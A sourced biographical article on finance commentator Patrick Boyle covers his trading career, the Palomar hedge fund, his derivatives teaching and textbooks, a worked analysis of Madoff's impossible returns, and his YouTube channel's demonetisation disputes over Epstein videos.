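# Patrick Boyle: hedge fund manager, finance teacher and YouTube commentator

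## From private banking to running a hedge fund

Patrick Boyle is an Irish finance professional who traded derivatives for banks and hedge funds and co-founded the London hedge fund Palomar Capital Management. He now reaches a far larger audience as a commentator through his YouTube channel and podcast, "Patrick Boyle On Finance", which have more than a million subscribers. He also teaches finance to master's students at two London universities and has written three textbooks. Part of his authority as a commentator comes from his years as a trader, so it matters what he did then and how much of it an outsider can check.

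A derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else, such as a share, an index or an interest rate. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a set price on a set date, so a trader who buys a stock-index future gains if the index ends above that price and loses if it ends below. An option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy (a call) or sell (a put) at a set price, called the strike. A hedge fund is a lightly regulated investment fund for wealthy or professional investors that may borrow, use derivatives and bet on falling prices. Traders call a bet on a rising price "long" and a bet on a falling price "short". Boyle worked in quantitative trading, which means trading by rules derived from past market data and tested on it.

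### Boston in the dot-com boom

Boyle took a bachelor's degree in management at Trinity College Dublin and later a master's in finance at London Business School. His King's College London staff profile, *Patrick Boyle*, lists both degrees without years and gives 1997 as the start of his finance career. Boyle gave the year as 1998 in a podcast interview, Chat with Traders' *Lessons from Financial History and False Expectations in the Markets* (2023, machine-made transcript). Chandler's *Niederhoffer initiate and UK finance professor launches hedge fund* (2012) supports the earlier date, crediting him with a 15-year career by July 2012 that started in private banking when he was 21.

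That job was in private wealth management at Bank of America in Boston, according to the author biography in AbeBooks' *Patrick Boyle*. His department bought shares and bonds for clients and held them. He had owned shares since he was 14, when his father persuaded him to invest a summer's wages, so he already had a small, dull, diversified portfolio when the bubble came.

Boyle still half believed in the boom. He and his friends used to work out their future wealth by assuming a return of 20% a year, which multiplies money about sixfold in a decade. When a company had no earnings, brokers compared its price with the number of clicks on its website instead. Late in December 1999 Boyle put a couple of thousand dollars into a Janus technology fund. He remembers buying at the very top, though the Nasdaq index kept rising until March 2000. He credits luck and older colleagues, who told him to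 wait and see, with keeping the mistake small.

By his own account, Boyle could see which businesses the internet would ruin. Publishers of telephone directories were selling shares to the public at the time, and he could not think who would still want a phone book. But knowing which technology would win did not help him work out what its shares were worth, and he says he was too young to notice that the prices made no sense.

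### Niederhoffer and Dimson

At the bank, Boyle was too young to put in front of clients. The people who managed money there were in their forties or older and could say what had worked in the 1970s. He decided to get that experience second-hand, from books and from price histories that were free online in the late 1990s. He tested how shares had behaved when interest rates rose or fell, and whether cheap companies had done better than fast-growing ones.

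Boyle was looking for rules that a long-term investor could follow for years, but he kept finding patterns that lasted days. Though he does not spell this out, short patterns are easier to find because ten years of data contain about 2,500 trading days but only one or two interest rate cycles, so a daily pattern can be tested many more times. The patterns were no use to his employer, but they drew him towards trading.

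Then he read *The Education of a Speculator* by Victor Niederhoffer, an American trader and former partner of George Soros, and began sending Niederhoffer his studies. Niederhoffer wrote back with criticism. Boyle could not yet tell a real effect from chance, and he kept finding trades that seemed profitable only because he had left out trading costs. One involved closed-end funds, which have a fixed number of shares that trade on an exchange, so the share price can differ from the value of the fund's holdings. Boyle tested buying funds that traded below that value and shorting those that traded above it. The trade made a small profit before commissions, which would have taken all of it, and Niederhoffer told him to look for larger profits.

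About a year after Boyle read the book, Niederhoffer offered him a job. He gave Bank of America two weeks' notice and moved to Connecticut, where he started trading futures in 2001. After a month or two, he brought Niederhoffer the best strategy he had ever seen. Niederhoffer replied that it was too good to be true and that the code must contain an error. Boyle was indignant, but he checked and found that he had swapped two variables, so his program was using the present to predict the past.

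At London Business School, Boyle came to the same suspicion through financial history. His thesis adviser was Elroy Dimson, a financial historian who had assembled stock returns from many countries going back to 1900. Boyle concludes from that record that an amateur who expects to earn much more than any investor has ever earned is almost certainly wrong. He also likes to repeat Dimson's definition of risk, that more things can happen than will happen. This definition is awkward for a quantitative trader because a test on past data can include only events that happened.

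Boyle went on to work as a portfolio manager at the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), the American hedge fund firm Millennium and the Japanese bank Nomura. Queen Mary University of London, where he teaches, lists the three employers without dates. In London he worked on proprietary trading desks, which are teams inside a bank that trade with the bank's own money. He describes them as hedge funds backed by the bank's infrastructure, with hedge fund pay.

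### How he says he traded

By his own account, Boyle made a large number of short-term trades, each with a small expected profit, so that the profits would add up. He watched markets until he suspected a regular pattern, tested the idea on past data with transaction costs included, and traded it if it survived. He resents the notion that such work is mechanical, because in his view the money comes from thinking of the question to test. In an interview with Chat with Traders, he also warned that a profit, even over several years, may be luck or a reward for a risk the trader has not noticed.

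The danger he stresses most is a high rate of winning. Some of the strategies he tested won about 90% of the time, and on longer stretches of data they still did, but the remaining 10% of trades lost more than the rest had earned. Take a trade that gains 1 unit nine times in ten and loses 12 units the tenth time. Its average result is

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 12 = −0.3 units per trade.

Ten typical trades gain 9 units and lose 12. With those odds, the trader breaks even only if the rare loss is no bigger than 9 units. The flaw can take time to notice because the chance of ten wins in a row is about 35%, so roughly one trader in three would start with a perfect record and apparently good reason to raise the stakes. Niederhoffer's own fund had collapsed in October 1997 after selling put options, which brings in small regular payments and an occasional ruinous loss.

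The same arithmetic applies to a figure that Boyle gave a reporter around 2013, in a feature carried by the NZ Herald. He compared his work to weather forecasting and said that one could put the probability of a rise between the market's open and close at, for example, 65%. That was an illustration of the odds for a single day. It was not the share of his trades that made money, and without the sizes of the gains and losses it would reveal little if it were. (His feel for such numbers can slip in conversation. In 2023 he said that markets rise on eight days out of ten, when the true figure for American shares is a little over half.)

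In his experience, no rule lasted. He explains this with an idea that Niederhoffer had taken from a book on horse betting by Robert Bacon, who called it the principle of ever-changing cycles. Suppose the biggest horse in a race wins 40% of the time and pays 2 units for each unit staked. A bettor who always backs it makes 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 units a race on average. When other bettors notice and back the same horse, the payout drops to 1 unit. The horse still wins 40% of the time, but the bettor now loses an average of 0.2 units a race.

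Boyle's market example is convertible bond arbitrage, which means buying underpriced bonds that can turn into shares and hedging away the other risks. It made a fortune for Ken Griffin, founder of the hedge fund firm Citadel. By the early 2000s investors were pouring money into new funds that copied the trade, and there were too few mispriced bonds for them all. This kind of crowding explains why Boyle spent so much of his time on research, a share he once put at 90%.

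The word "cycles" is apt because some strategies that stop working later start again. Boyle kept analysing the ones he had pulled from live trading, and during the financial crisis he saw several work that had last done so in the volatile markets of the early 2000s. He argues that patterns exist because of how people behave, and that frightened people behave differently from bored ones. He built a model that used volatility, among other measures, to find past periods resembling the present and favour the trades that had worked then. The theory is plausible, but a trader could use it to excuse almost any losing spell, since he can always hope that the right conditions will return.

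Boyle had a lasting bias against short positions, because markets rise over time and a short seller bets against that trend. He cut his short positions to very little whenever central banks were lowering interest rates. He says that even in the worst of the crisis, he made more money from the rebounds than from the falls.

### The worst day

Boyle's hardest day of trading was Martin Luther King Day, 21 January 2008, when the French bank Société Générale began selling the positions of Jérôme Kerviel, a trader who had secretly built up an enormous bet on European share indices. The Federal Reserve announced an emergency cut in interest rates the next morning. Boyle mentions both the holiday and the cut but mistakenly gives the year as 2007, when the holiday fell on 15 January and no such cut followed.

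He was working in London. The American stock market was shut for the holiday, so he expected nothing to happen and came to the office in jeans. European prices then started to collapse, and he bought a fair-sized position based on his signals. The market steadied, fell, steadied and fell again. When futures on the American S&P 500 index stopped falling, he thought the market had calmed, but then realised that they had fallen by the most the exchange allowed in one session. He sold out with the largest loss he had ever made and, still in jeans, explained it to senior management.

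Prices shot up after the rate cut. The signals that had just led him to a humiliating loss now pointed to buying again, and he made himself do it. Because of the holiday, the bank's systems averaged the two days together. He won back enough for the official figure to look respectable, which hid the worst day of his career.

Boyle draws a lesson about position size. Markets had been very quiet, and his system set its positions partly by recent volatility, so the shock made it trade smaller shortly before the worst of the crisis. That is a useful feature in a trading system. But the recovery owed a good deal to a Federal Reserve decision that he could not have predicted from his signals, and it is hard to tell whether a trader who buys again after a crushing loss is disciplined or desperate.

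Exchange rules also shaped Boyle's trading. During earlier turmoil, exchanges had cancelled trades made at extreme prices. A trader who bought at the bottom and sold a little higher could later have the purchase cancelled but not the sale, which left him short in a rising market. So quantitative traders, including Boyle, set their programs to stop after any very large move. He thinks this explains much of the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within the hour, because the automated buyers had all switched off. He doubts the popular explanation that one London trader's fake orders caused the crash, since he had seen such orders for years, but he concedes that nobody really knows.

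### Palomar

Boyle does not think of himself as a natural entrepreneur, and says he enjoyed almost every job he had. He started a fund because the jobs were disappearing. After the financial crisis, governments controlled or pressured the banks and wanted them to take less risk. No chief executive wanted to explain to Congress why a few fast traders in London had lost a lot of money. Boyle finds this funny, because the big losses had come from home loans. He had also watched colleagues move from one hedge fund to another. He reasoned that running his own fund with only five clients would be like having five jobs, since one client could leave without ending his career.

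Many bank traders were making the same move. Institutional Investor's *Nomura Prop Trader Plans $400M HF Firm* describes the head of a proprietary trading desk at Nomura, one of Boyle's former employers, who planned a Hong Kong fund with up to $200 million from the bank. *Born after the Volcker Rule* (Bowe, 2023) collects later cases from JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and Citigroup. The Volcker Rule is the American law that bars banks from most trading on their own account.

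Palomar was a small member of this crowd. Boyle founded it with Jesse McDougall, who had spent five years on the equity derivatives proprietary desk at Barclays Capital, according to Queen Mary University of London's *Jesse McDougall*. *Company Overview for PALOMAR CAPITAL MANAGEMENT LLP (OC366560)*, from the official British register Companies House, dates the partnership from 15 July 2011. A year later Chandler reported that the fund would launch in September 2012 with $50 million. Part of the money was to come from well-known hedge fund figures, an institution, a family office (a firm that invests one family's wealth) and Boyle himself. Chandler did not name the outside backers. No public document confirms that the fund opened on time or at that size. O'Reilly's *Pricing and Hedging Financial Derivatives* thanks Boyle and McDougall in its acknowledgements and mentions that one of its two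 writers has money in the fund.

According to *Palomar Capital Management*, by the data company Preqin, the firm dealt only in heavily traded futures in developed markets, followed systematic rules, and aimed for steady returns that did not depend on whether shares went up. It did not do high-frequency trading, which seeks to profit from price changes within thousandths of a second. The reporter whose feature ran in the NZ Herald found Boyle and McDougall in a small room in a north London town house, with three screens and a program Boyle had written. He showed the reporter a chart on which the fund rose faster than London's FTSE index and did not dip when the market did.

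That chart is about as close as the public can get to Palomar's results, but the article gives no figures from it. No audited record of the fund's returns is public. Preqin's open profile shows neither returns nor assets, and lists the firm's only fund as liquidated. The partnership's accounts would not show the fund's returns either, because they cover the management business rather than the investors' money, and the recent ones are unaudited. Endole's *Palomar Capital Management LLP*, a summary of the partnership's filings, shows that it had no assets left by March 2025. The partnership applied to be removed from the register in October 2025.

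Boyle had left by then. He sold Palomar in 2018 and stayed on as a director until 2020, according to his guest biographies for two episodes of the Hidden Forces podcast, *Is Modern Capitalism Broken?* (2024) and the later *SpaceX, Europe's China Problem, and the Populist Backlash*. Neither biography names the buyer or the price. The only lead in the filings is a person listed at both the partnership and a company called London and Oxford Capital Markets, but a shared name does not prove a sale. "Sold" is compatible with Preqin's "liquidated", since a buyer can take over a management firm for its software or licences and close the fund.

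### Does he still manage money?

Descriptions of Boyle disagree on whether he is still a hedge fund manager, sometimes within a few months of each other. Both universities still call him a founding partner of Palomar, which is true but misleading if read as a current post. *Patrick Boyle On Finance*, his podcast page, describes him as a "quantitative hedge fund manager", and a listing of his channel, *Patrick Boyle* (2026), still had "hedge fund manager" in September 2026. Other hosts have described him as an "ex-hedge fund manager", in an early episode of The Plain Bagel's *Patrick Boyle*, and as a "former" one, in Overpriced JPEGs' *Former Hedge Fund Manager Patrick Boyle Talks YouTube Success*.

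Outdated biographies still online would explain most of this, but not what Boyle told Chat with Traders in February 2023. Asked how 2022 had gone, he called it one of his better years, and he spoke in the present tense about removing weak strategies from his live system. The S&P 500 fell by almost a fifth in 2022, so he was claiming to have traded well in a bad market, more than two years after he had given up his last known role at Palomar.

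He most likely kept trading his own money with the methods he had used at the fund. He may also have traded for someone else under an arrangement that never became public. No source names a fund that he has run for outside investors since 2020, so "former hedge fund manager" is the safer description. The only evidence for his good year in 2022, as for Palomar's returns, is his own account.

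## Teaching derivatives and writing textbooks

Boyle's teaching is better documented publicly than his trading. He has taught at Queen Mary University of London since 2009, two years before he founded Palomar. Queen Mary lists two classes for him, Financial Derivatives and Portfolio Management, both for master's students in finance. At King's Business School, part of King's College London, he teaches derivatives to postgraduates in banking and finance, asset pricing and finance analytics. His latest biography for Hidden Forces adds a new class on financial history without naming the university.

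King's gives no start date for Boyle, but he was there by the academic year 2017–18. King's College London's *Teaching Excellence Awards* (2018) lists him among the business school staff shortlisted that June. The publisher's description of his first textbook, from 2015, says he was teaching at the "University of London", but both universities belong to that federation, so the description does not show whether he was at King's by then.

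### The title and the award

Both universities call Boyle a visiting professor, but King's College London also heads his profile "Professor of Finance", and interviewers tend to drop the word "visiting" too. The visiting title has no single definition. *Honorary and Academic Titles*, the rules of Royal Holloway, another University of London college, defines a visiting professor as a person of distinction who is not on the staff and gives the department at most a fifth of their time. *What are honorary appointments?*, guidance from one of King's College London's faculties, describes visiting posts as fixed-term, with set duties in teaching or research.

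Boyle's visiting title fits Queen Mary's rules less well. Queen Mary University of London's *Honorary & Visiting Status & Titles Policy & Procedure* (2025) reserves visiting titles for people of equivalent standing at another academic institution and honorary ones for people who bring in other skills. Read literally, that would make Boyle, a hedge fund manager, an honorary professor, unless King's and Queen Mary are each counting his post at the other. More likely, departments use the title loosely for experienced practitioners who teach. His title does not imply a research career. His highest listed degree is a master's, and the publications that King's selects for its profile of him are two textbooks.

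In 2019 he won King's award for Innovation in Teaching. Students nominate staff for these prizes, and a student panel chose that year's final winners, according to King's College London's *Five Faculty staff awarded King's Education awards* (2019). The arts faculty had its own winner in the same category. His profile does not mention what the innovation was. It may have been the lessons he put on YouTube, but that is a guess. Students nominated him again in 2022, once alone and once in a team of five, according to King's College London's *King's Education Awards 2022* (2022).

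### Three textbooks under four titles

Booksellers carry four titles under Boyle's name, but his biographies credit him with three textbooks. The main one is *Trading and Pricing Financial Derivatives*, which he wrote with Jesse McDougall, his partner at Palomar. King's dates the first edition to December 2015. According to that edition's description, they wrote it as the core textbook for their own university courses and intended it to suit undergraduates, postgraduates and people studying alone. The academic publisher De Gruyter released the second edition as an e-book on 17 December 2018 with a copyright date of 2019, which explains why catalogues give different years. It has 268 pages and assumes no advanced mathematics, but includes the formulas for readers who want them. The German bookseller Lehmanns lists the paperback as out of print.

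Boyle advertises a fourth title, *Derivatives for the Trading Floor*, also written with McDougall, alongside his podcast. It is almost certainly the same book as their other derivatives title. Its description repeats that of the 2015 edition nearly word for word, including the suggestion that "many self study investors" may find it useful, and the count of three textbooks is correct only if the two titles are the same book. Boyle and McDougall may have revised the text, but the description mentions no new material, so a reader who owns either version probably has little reason to buy the other.

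*Corporate Finance: Investment and Advisory Applications*, also written with McDougall, is the least documented of the three. King's dates it to 10 December 2017 but lists no publisher. The title suggests it is for people who invest in companies or advise them on deals, rather than for traders.

Boyle wrote *Statistics for the Trading Floor* alone. The 308-page book came out on 14 May 2020 and covers the quantitative methods that investment professionals use. It is marketed as "the best book on statistics for investing". It is the closest of his books to his old job, which was largely to tell real patterns from chance.

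### From futures to risk management

The derivatives book gives a fair idea of the course it was written for. In the first chapter, Boyle and McDougall sort the people in the market by motive. A corn farmer and a cereal maker who fix a price in advance are both hedgers, because each gets rid of a risk. A speculator takes on risk to make a profit, and Boyle and McDougall choose not to distinguish speculators from investors.

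In the chapter, Boyle and McDougall use "arbitrage" in its strict academic sense of a trade that costs nothing, can never lose money and might make some. Traders often use the word for any clever trade on a price difference. Boyle and McDougall add that true arbitrage almost never exists in practice, and that marketers apply the word to strategies that fall far short of the definition. The convertible bond "arbitrage" that Boyle saw become too crowded to be profitable doesn't meet it either.

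They insist on the definition because nearly all the pricing methods later in the book depend on it. The binomial tree comes in chapter 6, after futures, options and simple option trades. Suppose a share costs 100 and will be worth either 110 or 90 next month, and interest rates are zero. A call with a strike of 100 will then be worth either 10 or nothing. An investor can match those payoffs by buying half a share for 50 and borrowing 45 towards the cost. Next month this package will be worth 55 − 45 = 10 if the share rises and 45 − 45 = 0 if it falls. The package costs 5, so the call must cost 5 too. If the call traded at 6, anyone could sell it, buy the package and keep 1 without risk.

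Two traders who disagree completely about where a share is going should still agree on the price of a call option on it, because that price does not depend on the chance of a rise. Students often find this hard to believe.

A longer tree repeats this step many times. Chapter 7 covers the Black-Scholes model, which amounts to a tree with infinitely many tiny steps. It gives an option's price from the share price, the strike, the time left, the interest rate and the volatility (how much the share price moves). The next two chapters show how traders can use the formula. The "Greeks" measure how an option's price responds to each input. In the example above, the half share is the Greek called delta, and dynamic hedging means adjusting that holding as the share price moves.

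Chapter 11, on volatility smiles, deals with a flaw in the Black-Scholes model, which assumes one volatility for all strikes even though market prices imply different ones. Later chapters cover more complicated products and interest rate swaps. Chapter 16 covers risk management with value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, such as on one day in a hundred. The last two chapters apply option pricing to companies and to business decisions, such as whether to abandon a project.

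### The Madoff lesson

Boyle told Chat with Traders that he takes his students through the Bernard Madoff case and asks what someone who understood derivatives could have known before the fraud collapsed. Madoff, an American broker and former chairman of the Nasdaq exchange, ran a giant Ponzi scheme, in which earlier investors receive money from later ones instead of real profits. It collapsed in December 2008, shortly before Boyle began to teach.

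According to Boyle, Madoff reported returns of about 12% a year over a very long period with almost no volatility. At his peak, he gave professional investors an explanation specific enough to check, which was that he used a split-strike conversion on large American companies in the S&P 100 index.

A split-strike conversion means holding shares while buying a put below the current price and selling a call above it. Take shares at 100, a put at 97 and a call at 103, and suppose the call brings in exactly what the put costs. If S is the share price when the options expire, the position is worth

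S + max(97 − S, 0) − max(S − 103, 0) = min(max(S, 97), 103).

| Share price at expiry | Put pays | Call costs | Position is worth | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 7 | 0 | 97 | −3% |
| 99 | 0 | 0 | 99 | −1% |
| 101 | 0 | 0 | 101 | +1% |
| 110 | 0 | 7 | 103 | +3% |

The put limits any loss to 3%, and the call limits any gain to 3%. Between the two strikes, the options have no effect, and the investor earns the same return as from owning the shares alone. Leaving dividends aside, the position therefore loses money in every month the shares fall.

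A steady 12% a year is about 0.95% a month. To earn that from this position, the shares would have to rise almost exactly 0.95% every month. American shares fall in a little over a third of months, so the strategy should have lost money in roughly 75 of the 215 months.

Sherwood News found that Fairfield Sentry, a fund that passed its clients' money to Madoff, reported gains in 198 of 215 months. Its largest monthly loss was 0.64%, so the small fall to 99 in the table would have been its worst month in almost 18 years.

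Some professionals doubted Madoff's returns at the time. One warning in the files of the SEC, the American markets regulator, came from someone whose firm had run a similar protected product. That product earned about two-thirds of the market's return and lost money when the market fell. Madoff was then reporting 3 losing months out of 87, which the writer thought impossible with the strategy Madoff advertised. Institutional Investor's *Madoff Tops Charts; Skeptics Ask How* found traders, consultants and rival managers who doubted the steadiness of the returns more than their size.

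### Testing it on real prices

They were right to worry about the steadiness. *Mr. Madoff's Amazing Returns* (2009), by Carole Bernard and Phelim Boyle (a finance professor in Canada, not Patrick Boyle), is the best-known published test. It compares Fairfield Sentry's reported returns from December 1990 to October 2008 with those of a split-strike conversion on the S&P 500, a broader index with cheaper options. The hypothetical investor bought a put 5% below the index and sold a call 5% above it, let both expire after a month, and repeated this 215 times.

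| December 1990 to October 2008 | Average return a year | Volatility a year |
|---|---|---|
| Fairfield Sentry, as reported | 10.59% | 2.45% |
| S&P 500 with dividends | 9.64% | 14.28% |
| Simulated split-strike conversion | 11.68% | 10.72% |

The simulated strategy earned slightly more than Madoff claimed, so the return alone would not have exposed him, but it was more than four times as volatile. The Sharpe ratio, a common measure that combines the two, divides the return above a safe interest rate by the volatility. Fairfield Sentry's was 2.47 and the simulation's was 0.657. In their theoretical model, with ordinary assumptions about the index, no option strategy has a Sharpe ratio above about 0.31 over a year.

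Even the simulation overstates the strategy's return, because it prices both options at the same volatility. Investors pay extra for protection against a crash, so puts below the market price are relatively expensive and calls above it relatively cheap, a pattern known as the volatility smile. Someone who buys the put and sells the call therefore pays a relatively high price and receives a relatively low one. When Bernard and Phelim Boyle used market prices for the options, the return fell by about 5 percentage points a year. The classroom example, which assumes equal premiums, therefore also makes Madoff's strategy look better than it would be in practice.

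The risk firm Riskdata tried strikes at distances other than 5%, as well as other expiry dates and intervals between trades. At best, it matched the return of the S&P 100, according to *Quantitative tests pointed to Madoff fraud, says Riskdata*. Puts with strikes very close to the current price do produce a smooth record, but they use up most of the return.

Brilliance at choosing shares probably doesn't explain Madoff's reported returns, though it is harder to rule out. Bernard and Phelim Boyle cite a calculation that he would have needed to beat the market by 8.5% a year through stock-picking alone, and by more if the options were realistically priced. They argue that anyone who could do that would not have needed to buy so much protection. Fairfield Sentry also told its investors that the shares were a basket of 40 to 50 meant to follow the index closely, which left little room to beat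 it.

Patrick Boyle went further, telling Chat with Traders that Madoff could not have got his returns even by using the ten best of the hundred shares each month. If he meant the best with hindsight, the arithmetic doesn't support this. In most months at least ten large shares out of a hundred rise by 3% or more, and a position that gained its maximum of 3% every month would make about 43% a year. Nobody can pick shares that well, but the spreadsheet rules out Madoff's returns only for someone without extraordinary foresight. The case against Madoff therefore rests partly on how unlikely such foresight is.

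### Where else the money could have come from

The test shows that the reported returns did not come from the stated strategy, but it cannot identify their actual source. Either a Ponzi scheme or real but illegal profits from somewhere else would fit the numbers.

Boyle suspects that many of Madoff's investors took him for a crook, but "their crook", who cheated the customers of his large brokerage business and shared the proceeds with the fund. Boyle credits Madoff with inventing payment for order flow, in which a trading firm pays brokers to send it their customers' orders. He had studied the practice in a university ethics class before the fraud came out.

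Telling the two explanations apart takes different evidence, such as an independent bank's confirmation that the shares exist or a counterparty's confirmation that the option trades took place. Boyle advises investors to build the spreadsheet and avoid the meeting, because people who met Madoff found him charming and left with their doubts settled. That would protect an honest investor. But an investor who already suspected a profitable crime could have run the same spreadsheet, found that the official story was false, and felt reassured.

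## The YouTube channel: growth, style and a dispute over advertising

Boyle's YouTube channel dates from about January 2019, a month after the second edition of his derivatives textbook came out. He began with short lessons on derivatives, and the channel's description does not reflect what came later. In July 2026, the version shown on yt2009, an alternative website for browsing YouTube, still said that the channel was "all about quantitative finance" and would teach derivatives, corporate finance and statistics.

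By the autumn of 2022 he was mostly commenting on the news. My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast Patrick Boyle On Finance* lists at least seven episodes for September 2022, on subjects including the falling pound, sanctions on Russia, frozen bank deposits in China and a nineteenth-century inventor with a fake engine. Those seven averaged about 19 minutes. He has since made fewer and longer videos. In July 2026, OutlierKit's *Patrick Boyle YouTube channel analysis* put his recent output at a little over one video a week, averaging 28 and a half minutes.

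That July, yt2009 listed 1.28 million subscribers for his channel, CreatorDB's *PBoyle* listed 1.27 million, and OutlierKit rounded the number to 1.3 million. OutlierKit also listed 177.1 million views across 470 videos. Six months earlier, the podcast page for Hidden Forces' *The Epstein Files Are Worse Than You Think* had listed nearly 150 million views. He therefore gained at least 27 million views in half a year, or roughly 150,000 a day, compared with an average of about 65,000 a day since 2019. CreatorDB also recorded 109,000 new subscribers in 90 days. It gives the same number for the whole year, probably because its records start in the spring.

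Boyle's most popular videos suggest that viewers came for stories of financial scandal and business failure rather than lessons in derivatives. OutlierKit's list includes videos on Jeffrey Epstein's money (4.7 million views), the fraudsters whom Forbes magazine had celebrated (2.4 million) and the decline of the office company WeWork (2.2 million), as well as a documentary about Charles Ponzi (2.1 million). A video on the failure of the metaverse drew 1.7 million. Boyle's classes also use the Madoff fraud, so the change of subject was smaller than it looks.

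### One man, one suit and several sources of income

In his videos, Boyle sits in front of a camera in a well-cut suit and talks for about half an hour. The audio also goes out as a podcast. He sometimes interviews a guest. In the November 2023 episode of Patrick Boyle on Finance about the trial of Sam Bankman-Fried, he talks alone for five and a half minutes and then interviews Tiffany Fong, who had attended every day of the trial. The opening is evidently scripted, because its sentences are complete and evenly paced, while in the interview he hesitates and restarts sentences.

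The blogger Precheur, in *YouTube Favorites #1*, praises the financial content as consistently solid but complains that the picture is sometimes out of focus and the sound mediocre. Boyle often links to the books and papers he has used, which most finance channels don't do. His notes for a 2024 episode on "pig butchering", in which scammers befriend people online and steer them into fake crypto investments, link to a book, a BBC documentary and an academic paper.

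Besides earning money from YouTube's advertising, Boyle uses his episode notes to ask for support through Patreon, where fans pay a regular subscription, and Buy Me a Coffee, where they can leave a tip. The notes also link to his textbooks. Companies pay him for sponsored segments too. CreatorDB lists five sponsors as of mid-2026, including the business software company Odoo and the data-removal service Incogni. None of the five is a trading app or a crypto exchange, which is consistent with a 2022 episode in which he discussed the influencers who had promoted Bankman-Fried's exchange.

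OutlierKit estimates that Boyle earns $9,000 to $12,000 a month from advertising, or $11,000 to $36,000 including sponsorship. These are guesses from public data. The split between advertising and sponsorship matters more than the totals, because sponsors pay Boyle directly and YouTube cannot stop those payments.

### How the jokes work

Bankman-Fried founded the crypto exchange FTX, and in November 2023 a New York jury convicted him of defrauding its customers and lenders. Boyle goes through the evidence plainly. FTX's sister firm, Alameda, could borrow up to $65 billion of customers' money, and Alameda's head had drawn up seven versions of the balance sheet. FTX calculated the advertised size of its insurance fund by multiplying the day's trading volume by a random number and dividing by a billion. Boyle concludes that "All of this is bad" and says he hopes anyone who was considering something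 similar has learned from Bankman-Fried's mistakes.

This understatement depends on the list before it. The facts are so extravagant that any strong word would distract from them, so Boyle picks the weakest one available and addresses the viewer as a possible fraudster who needs advice.

He also likes to take a claim literally. Bankman-Fried said he was making money to give it away, following effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with each donation. Boyle looked for someone who had benefited. He found spending on property, private jets, politicians and celebrities, but had yet to hear of "the starving person who received a loaf of bread from Sam". Fong replied that there had been some charitable donations, and that Bankman-Fried saw much of the other spending as a way to make more money first. Boyle's Madoff lesson takes a similar approach, but tests the claim more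 rigorously, with a spreadsheet rather than a joke.

Boyle uses the same method on governments. In January 2026 the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, described a military strike involving 150 aircraft as serving a routine warrant. Boyle wrote in his episode notes that, given a large enough aircraft carrier, "every parking ticket is technically a tactical operation".

Other jokes rely on a historical parallel. John Keely, the inventor with the fake engine, claimed that a quart of water could take a 30-car train from Philadelphia to New York. After his death, investigators found tubes of compressed air in his apparatus. Boyle called the episode "The Vaporware Salesman", after the software industry's word for products that companies announce and never deliver. The title links Keely to Silicon Valley, and Boyle leaves viewers to think of a modern company themselves.

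Boyle's parallels can also imply an accusation. In January 2026 the Justice Department opened a criminal investigation of Jerome Powell, chair of the Federal Reserve. Boyle titled his video "Will No One Rid Me of This Turbulent Priest?", the words traditionally attributed to Henry II before four knights killed Archbishop Thomas Becket. In that story, the king never ordered the killing. The title implies that Donald Trump likewise wanted the investigation and made sure others knew it, without giving an order. That may be right, but an allusion gives viewers less to check than an argument would.

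All of this relies on a flat delivery. When Boyle reports that Bankman-Fried showed no emotion as the verdict was read, he suggests the defendant may have been playing video games and missed it, and adds that he isn't sure what the rules are. He says this in the same voice he uses to state the number of charges. Precheur finds that some of the jokes take a few seconds to register, which is probably the intention.

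### The Epstein videos

Jeffrey Epstein was an American financier and convicted sex offender who died in jail in 2019 while awaiting trial for sex trafficking. In about August 2025, Boyle discussed the source of Epstein's fortune in the video "Epstein - Follow The Money!". YouTube then demonetised Boyle's entire channel, meaning it stopped running advertisements on his videos.

Rude Vulture's *Economics Professor Had His Channel Demonetized For Analyzing Epstein's Wealth* quotes Boyle's account from his interview with Hidden Forces. The Epstein video had been drawing far more viewers than usual, and then the views stopped. He looked into it and found that the channel had lost its ads. A support representative restored them on every video except that one, which an automated review had judged inappropriate. Boyle asked for a person to review it. Ten minutes later he was told that a person had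 done so and agreed with the decision, although his videos typically run about half an hour. He put the decision down to a mistake and let it go.

Rude Vulture writes that YouTube left the video "offline". This must mean "without ads", because OutlierKit still listed it as the channel's most-viewed video in July 2026.

In late December 2025 Boyle published a video, "The Epstein Files Are Worse Than You Think!", about the first FBI records that the government had released. PPC Land, a marketing news site, gives the fullest account of the advertising dispute but dates the video to 27 December 2024, a year too early. The podcast version, Boyle's *The Epstein Files are Worse Than You Think!* (2025), came out on 28 December 2025, and the video discusses statements that Kash Patel made as director of the FBI, a job he took in February 2025.

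According to PPC Land, Boyle focused on the agencies' behavior. The FBI had known of allegations since 1996. Patel had said there were no perpetrators besides Epstein, but the files mentioned ten possible co-conspirators. Many of the redactions appeared to break the law under which Congress had ordered the release.

The video reached a million views within two days and was running 40% ahead of his previous best. YouTube then restricted advertising on it, which Boyle saw as a yellow dollar sign on his dashboard. He again asked for a human review. YouTube replied that the video contained "controversial issues throughout", so he could not fix it by cutting a passage. This time only this video lost its ads. Hidden Forces introduced the interview by saying that his channel had been demonetised, which was true of the earlier dispute. This is probably why accounts differ.

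### Was it censorship?

Boyle answered on 5 January 2026 with a 19-minute episode called "YouTube Censorship: The Video They Didn't Want You to See!". Despite its title, he blames a broken business model rather than a conspiracy. In his notes he calls demonetisation "soft censorship" and says the model penalises serious journalism and rewards harmless entertainment.

PPC Land stresses that the video contained no profanity, violence or descriptions of crimes, and that 98.9% of some 90,000 ratings were likes. Neither fact answers YouTube's stated reason. YouTube's advertising guidelines have a separate category for "controversial issues", which covers distressing subjects such as child abuse, so a video can lose ads because of its topic even if nothing in it is graphic. Advertisers may well want to avoid such a video even if viewers like it.

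The stronger complaint is that YouTube applies its rules unevenly. Boyle consulted someone with a larger channel who had made several videos about Epstein and never lost the ads. Unlike Boyle, that person bleeped out sensitive words. PPC Land takes the difference in treatment as a sign that YouTube favours established uploaders. The bleeping could explain it just as well, since an article excerpted on Slashdot in 2023 described software that scans automatic transcripts for individual words and catches even educational uses that the rules allow.

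Boyle also observed that the video's views stopped climbing at about the time the yellow sign appeared, and he inferred that YouTube had stopped recommending it because it no longer carried ads. The inference is reasonable, since this had happened to him twice, and the first time the whole channel lost its ads and its views together. YouTube also earns less from showing a video without ads, but the company has long denied that its recommendations take advertising status into account.

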